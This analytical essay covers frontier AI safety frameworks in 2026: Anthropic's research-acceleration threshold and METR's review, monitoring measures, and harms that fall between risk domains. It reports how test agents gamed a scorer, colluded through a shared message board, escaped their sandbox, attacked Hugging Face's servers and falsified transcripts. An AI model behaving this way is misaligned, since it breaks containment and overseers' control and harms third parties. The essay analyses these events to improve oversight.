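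The index measures who does the research, not how fast it goes. If Claude began doing a quarter of the tasks, but not the ones holding up the next model, the index would rise and the pace would hardly change. So the 26% figure alone can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its acceleration threshold.

To measure pace, Anthropic compares the benchmark scores of successive models. In August it estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it is not surprising that METR found the July models might plausibly have crossed the line. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed" at that time.

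METR reviewed the August report as part of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The investigation also produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, give the assessment's main estimates, which the table lists beside Anthropic's index.

| Measure | Result | Why it could mislead |
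|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August | AI helps to rate AI's work |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Informal polls and interviews |
| Benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace (1.5 to 2.8) | Covers only what benchmarks measure |
| Pace of AI improvement overall | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Depends on METR's judgement |
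| Share of the speed-up that comes from AI | About 80% | Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning |

The table shows that productivity figures are not a measure of progress, since staff said they were 12 times as productive but the models improved only about twice as fast. Part of the gap may be exaggeration, and part is probably that experiments still need time on scarce chips, however quickly staff write the code.

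The range in the fourth row is wide. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold scale-up. A year at 1.3 times that pace would bring about a 17-fold scale-up, and a year at 3 times would bring a 729-fold one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that those factors cannot explain why it has lasted. This fits Anthropic's August account, in which factors other than Anthropic's models caused the 2025 speed-up and the models became important in sustaining it.

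The last two rows don't settle whether the observed acceleration crosses the threshold, because the July wording is ambiguous about which pace to compare against. Suppose the pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. The actual pace is about 1.7 times that, which is short of double. If the comparison is with the old pace, the factor is 2 and the threshold is met. On METR's central estimates, the choice of comparison determines whether the threshold is met.

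People who have studied the evidence disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report and the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and extrapolating from one year of acceleration requires assuming that it will soon be able to do so.

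### A company judging its own speed

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump with the Mythos models. The acceleration shows up in data that includes the models Anthropic did not release. Anthropic finished training three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up also depend on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times includes the newest internal models. Some of the increase across these figures comes from adding better models to the data, rather than from research speeding up between cards.

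Experts without inside data underestimated the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their error is a good reason to want evaluators inside companies. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, though, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google is moving as fast.

Even a company's internal data can lag, because benchmark scores for a finished model reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic conceded this in stages while preparing to go public. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

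Relying on expectations is sensible when evidence arrives late, because a company that waited for a clear trend would act after the change it wanted to prepare for. But it makes the judgement much harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models.

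Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive security work, which gives it a reason to delay the announcement, but the announcement may also persuade investors that the company's research is getting faster. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has said it activated part of its policy, and that the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's incentives don't show that its judgement about the threshold is wrong, but they are reasons for somebody else to examine it.

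#### Evidence that could speed up rivals

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

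Companies have a legitimate competitive reason to redact evidence about how much AI speeds up their research. The most convincing evidence is a description of what makes the research faster, which stays useful to competitors until they have tried it. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a company can usually publish a flaw its model found once somebody has fixed it. But a company could also cite competition to hide an embarrassing number, and readers can't tell which redactions are justified. They depend on METR, which could disclose that redactions had happened and roughly what they covered.

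### When outside review becomes mandatory

AI research automation is the only capability threshold in Anthropic's policy that can make outside review of a Risk Report mandatory. A model that crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger this requirement, however much of the report the company redacted. Otherwise, outside review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and that review may be private.

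The automatic duty applies only if the report is also "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines this as leaving out so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition.

The terms of a mandatory review are fairly strict:

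- The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can have no close personal relationships there.
- The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.
- Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them.
- Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

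These rules would apply in the domain where outsiders need them most, because the evidence is so hard to publish. Their weak point is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It based its November determination on future models. Anthropic's list of plans for this threshold also mentions outside review, but according to a footnote, the list adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere in the policy. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and whether it requires a review depends on what Anthropic concludes about the models the report covers.

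### What Anthropic does past the threshold

Much of the planned work borrows from other domains. For example, Anthropic wanted its internal red-teaming to outperform the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It tested an automated system on its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with bounties run between April and September. Better classifiers make a fast-improving model less dangerous to release, but they don't make it easier to follow what the model does in the company's research.

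The plan for an "eyes on everything" state addresses that. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Business Today reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it happened. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

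Anthropic's two newest measures concern the pace of AI development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also wants legal limits on recursive self-improvement.

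The other measure is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build stronger ones. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian-language report, describes the wait as experimental and says safety research is exempt. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 roughly five or six weeks apart, so two weeks is about a third of that interval. The real slowdown will be smaller, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. But the wait gives evaluators two weeks to examine a model before its work shapes the next one.

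## Harms that cross domains or fall outside them

A safety case divided by domain can miss a harm in four ways, even if the argument in every domain is sound. An ability in one domain can defeat the safeguards in another. One event can belong to two domains without triggering the rules of either. A harm can fall outside every listed domain. And several abilities, each below its own threshold, can be dangerous in combination.

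### An ability in one domain that opens another

Suppose a developer has a good argument that its safeguards keep people from using its model to make biological weapons. Its filters block dangerous answers, and red-teamers found them hard to get past. Somebody then uses a hacking model, perhaps another company's, to break into the developer's network and copy the weights. The thief can run the model without the filters, so the red-teamers' results, though still correct for the filtered model, don't apply to the stolen copy.

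The invented figures from the biology argument show how much this could matter. Ten attempts a year, with filters that stop nineteen attackers in twenty, gave 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, and the same attempts without filters gave 0.2. If there is a 5% chance that a thief steals the weights and publishes them, the expected figure becomes

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195,

which is almost double. The biology conclusion therefore depends on the chance of theft, and that chance rises as hacking models improve anywhere in the world. A developer could change nothing about its model for a year and end up with a weaker safety case.

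Cyber capabilities could similarly add to biological risk by giving a model access to laboratory data. Biology tests measure what a model knows or can work out, but a model that could break into a university's network could copy the files describing an unpublished method.

The frameworks partly allow for this. They attach security requirements to thresholds in several domains, and OpenAI's cyber domain covers a model that damages OpenAI's own systems. But a company that bases its security on its models' biology rating will not automatically revisit it when models get better at hacking. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. That advice applies equally to AI companies guarding their model weights.

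### One event in two domains: the Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which were copies of several models. The most active model in what followed was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

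OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. Agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198.

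Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written after they spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and over 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI did not report any theft of model weights in its summary.

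The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string, so many kept attacking for days after they had the right answer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, which is enough to explain the attack without a hidden long-term aim.

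#### How each domain would have classified it

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. California sued the company in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general put the incident in a third category, calling it one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

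The table applies the three companies' frameworks to the incident. The entries are inferences from the wording of each framework.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High, with some evidence for Critical | No threshold | Probably outside the domain, which concerns people who misuse a model |
| Autonomy or misalignment | Research categories, which have no levels | Probably below the threshold, because nobody relied on these agents for high-stakes work | Probably the tracked level for stealth, which requires periodic risk assessments |
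| AI research | No evidence of faster research | No evidence of faster research | No evidence of faster research |

OpenAI's cyber entry is the most awkward. In July the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, below Critical because it could not complete attacks on hardened targets alone. The technical report says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This comes close to OpenAI's description of a Critical model, which can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI could reply that it rates single models, whereas hundreds of agents cooperated in the incident, and that the research prototype did most of the work. OpenAI's summary gives no rating for the prototype.

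Google would ask how well the agents could evade oversight. The agents did extensive research on altering their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful small-scale falsification, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It is unclear how much falsifying transcripts would have helped the agents evade OpenAI's real oversight.

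AI research thresholds would not have covered the incident because they measure the pace of progress, and the breach slowed OpenAI down. But the breach happened in the systems where researchers build the next models. An agent with administrator access to a research cluster might be able to alter training code or data. Several of Anthropic's sabotage pathways begin this way.

#### Whether any threshold required the missing safeguards

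During the tests, OpenAI did not use the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviews that it applies in its products, and it did not monitor the agents' written reasoning. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring result probably overstates how effective the monitors are, because OpenAI had by then improved them using lessons from this incident.

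OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. It also requires them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", but only at the Critical level, and no OpenAI model had that rating in July. The framework also asks for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Tens of thousands of agents is large-scale by any ordinary standard, but OpenAI was testing the models, and this requirement was probably meant for everyday work. On the most natural reading, no threshold in force required the safeguards that were missing.

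The framework is also circular here, because a developer runs cyber tests to decide a model's rating, and that rating determines its safeguards. The July models did their damage during the tests, before the rules that depend on the rating applied.

The rule worked better once a model had the right label, as in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The monitoring gap had a different cause. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so an evaluation of a research prototype was not monitored.

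#### Other test incidents of 2026

Other developers' models also attacked real systems during tests. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* groups this case with the four described earlier, in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside systems. During AISI's testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

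In the Meta and AISI cases, someone other than the developer was running the test. A developer's framework does not bind a testing company or a government institute, so even perfect thresholds at Meta would have left this route open unless its contracts with testers covered it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes another at OpenAI on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

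### Harms on no list

Concentration of power has no threshold in any of the three voluntary frameworks. Suppose that a head of government orders officials to falsify an election count. In the past, the plan might have failed because enough of them refused. With capable AI agents, the leader can replace those who refuse. The agents exploit no software flaws, give no help with weapons, do no AI research and hide nothing from the person instructing them. A developer could therefore correctly show that its model was acceptably safe in all four domains without addressing this harm.

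Capability thresholds are poorly suited to concentration of power. The model uses ordinary office skills, and the danger comes from who gives the orders and how many people they no longer need. Testing the model can't measure that, but rules about customers, contracts and outside audits of how customers use it could help. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. Competition could stop one AI company from dominating the market, but it would not stop a government from buying what it needs from any of them. The EU Code requires companies to look for further systemic risks, which gives them one formal way to add concentration of power to their lists.

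When a company's framework omits manipulation or nuclear weapons, the gap is easier to notice because at least one rival lists them. Suppose a political campaign uses a model to hold long private conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters, and the newest version is much more persuasive than the last. Google has a threshold for this ability, so it has a reason to test for it before release. OpenAI no longer rates persuasion, so its ratings would not reflect the improvement. It would probably first learn of the improvement from its investigators of influence operations, after the campaign had begun.

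A model that helped a small group past an obstacle in building a nuclear device would likewise count towards a threshold only at Google.

### Insiders

Employees of an AI company may have access to models with fewer safeguards than the public version, so insider misuse can arise in every domain. Google considers its baseline controls enough to deal with misuse by its own staff at its misuse thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Anthropic, by contrast, recommends that a company with a model past the automated R&D threshold protect against insiders, including its chief executive.

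Both positions make some sense in their own domain. A biologist at Google who wanted a weapon would be one of thousands of employees, subject to background checks, access logs and managers who could dismiss them. These controls can work because someone above the employee runs them, but a chief executive can order them off. With a model that does the work of a research staff, an executive would also need far fewer people to agree to a secret project, such as training the next model to favour the executive's own interests. Protection would have to come from people the executive can't overrule, such as an outside reviewer who can read the logs.

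Anthropic's recommendation is therefore the closest any of the three companies comes to a rule against concentration of power, but it applies only to models past that threshold. A model could help an executive take control of a company or a country before it could replace a research department.

Google's position is weakest for people who are only partly insiders, such as Anthropic's feedback contractors, who were neither employees nor ordinary customers. Their conversations ran without biological weapons filters for almost a year. A baseline designed for vetted staff would not have suited these contractors.

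AI agents can also behave like insiders. The agents on OpenAI's systems built their first message board in May using shared credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Limiting workers to the access they need is an old defence against dishonest staff, and it would have made that message board harder to build.

### Abilities that add up

Thresholds usually describe one model and one kind of ability. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the Hugging Face agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

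A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose that an attack has three steps and that one agent has a 1% chance of discovering how to do each. Working alone, it succeeds once in a million attempts. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes the attack is about 0.07%. If they share every discovery, the chance that somebody finds any given step is

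1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

and the chance that the group has all three is about 99.7%. Real agents would do worse than this, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things and not all of them cooperate. Some of the July agents refused to take part. Still, a test of a single agent would have rated these as harmless.

Abilities from different domains can also combine. In an extortion attempt against a hospital, for example, a model might write convincing messages to the staff, break in through an old software flaw, and then run the operation for a week without supervision. The messages need persuasion, which OpenAI doesn't rate. A model that can exploit an old flaw in a badly defended network might still be below High in cybersecurity. Working alone for a week is long-range autonomy, a research category with no levels. Each specialist team could correctly report that the model had not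 crossed a threshold in its field.

Thresholds in one domain usually depend on unstated assumptions about the others. A cyber threshold based on how well a novice does with the model assumes that the novice still has to plan the operation and trick the staff. If the model can also do those parts, the threshold is too high. A developer could check for this by running a few tests of complete attacks in which the model can use any of its abilities. Such tests are slow and expensive, and would need better containment than OpenAI had in July.

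### Searching beyond the list

One remedy is to keep looking for harms that nobody has listed, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023. Watching models at work seems to reveal some of them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests.

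METR wants companies to log every incident of agent misbehaviour. Investigators, ideally independent, would then work out what motivated the agents in the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. This would give developers a list of hazards that have actually occurred, rather than ones they have imagined. The list can't reveal a harm so large that its first occurrence would leave no chance to learn from it.

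The July incident shows that staff can notice a new kind of event without recognising its importance. A team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. When heavy agent traffic crashed the package service on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents rebuilt the board the next day. This was probably partly because each sign looked normal within one speciality, since a hacking test is supposed to probe a network and a stray note between two agents does no damage.

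### Triggers that don't depend on a domain

Another remedy is to add a category that cuts across the others. Google treats AI research this way, and OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards works similarly.

A broader version would tie protections to a model's overall capability. OpenAI's new monitoring rule does this by covering any model at least as capable as Sol, whatever its biology or cyber rating. The rule would have covered the July tests only if OpenAI had judged the research prototype's capability correctly, so a general trigger depends on the same judgement that OpenAI got wrong then.

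OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom reports that they want shared standards limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, with companies required to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as ability grows.

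A single general measure, such as perplexity, would catch a model whose many moderate skills add up to something dangerous. It has technical problems, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly concedes. Perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and they miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so nobody outside can check them. And a perplexity score doesn't show what kind of danger a model poses, so a developer wouldn't know whether to consult a virologist or a network engineer. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, which for most dangers would have to be specialised tests.

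### Dividing by stage of development

Developers can also divide the argument by stage of the model's life cycle. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its protections in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet connection | Several layers of isolation, and monitoring |
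| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring |
| Release | Outside users and whatever they connect to the model | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

In the research stage, OpenAI automatically stops a job if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company built a system called Control Room to do this. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before it produces any output. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room itself fails, no research job can run a model.

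The 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for raising an alert, and staff then have up to 30 more to confirm a false alarm before they should pause the job. The July agents exchanged nearly 600 messages and files an hour on average, so they could exchange hundreds before anyone had to stop them.

#### Safety cases for research runs

OpenAI must now link every research job in which a model works as an agent to an approved safety case. The requirement applies regardless of the model's ratings, so it would have covered the July tests. It also ends the circularity in the threshold system, because OpenAI has to argue that a test is safe before running it.

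It is unclear how much these safety cases contain. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and asked for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continued. Six weeks later the company required an approved safety case for each job. The term probably now includes much simpler documents than an aircraft manufacturer would write.

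A required safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, so a safety case based on the sandbox would have looked convincing. The September escape happened after OpenAI strengthened its isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents improve.

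OpenAI's outside evaluators are testing a misalignment argument that uses evidence from several stages. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess over four months:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
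- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Together the claims could reveal a model that behaves well in tests but badly in real work, which a pre-release test would miss. Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but points out that it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

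A list of stages can be incomplete, just as a list of domains can. The feedback platforms that Anthropic overlooked were for neither ordinary staff work nor the public, so a developer that divided its safety case into research, internal use and release could easily miss them too.

### Why developers keep the domains

Defenders of the domain structure can reply that the work remains specialised however a company arranges its documents. A virologist can judge a model's laboratory advice but not whether it has found a serious flaw in a browser. Tests and safeguards also differ between domains, since a filter for questions about pathogens does not stop an agent from escaping its sandbox. Even OpenAI's new rules depend on a domain, as the company applies its strictest security to work with Astra and its cyber models because those models could break out.

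The defenders can also point out that OpenAI had described the danger in advance under its cyber domain. On this view, the list of domains was adequate, and the mistake was starting the protections too late.

That is largely right about the Hugging Face incident, and it suggests dividing safety arguments by both stage and domain. The stage would determine when a developer needs an argument, and the domain would determine which experts and tests it needs to support one. Using both divisions does not help with concentration of power, which has no established test and no obvious team to write one. It also does not help much with combined abilities, because a company organised by speciality may have nobody whose job is to test them together.
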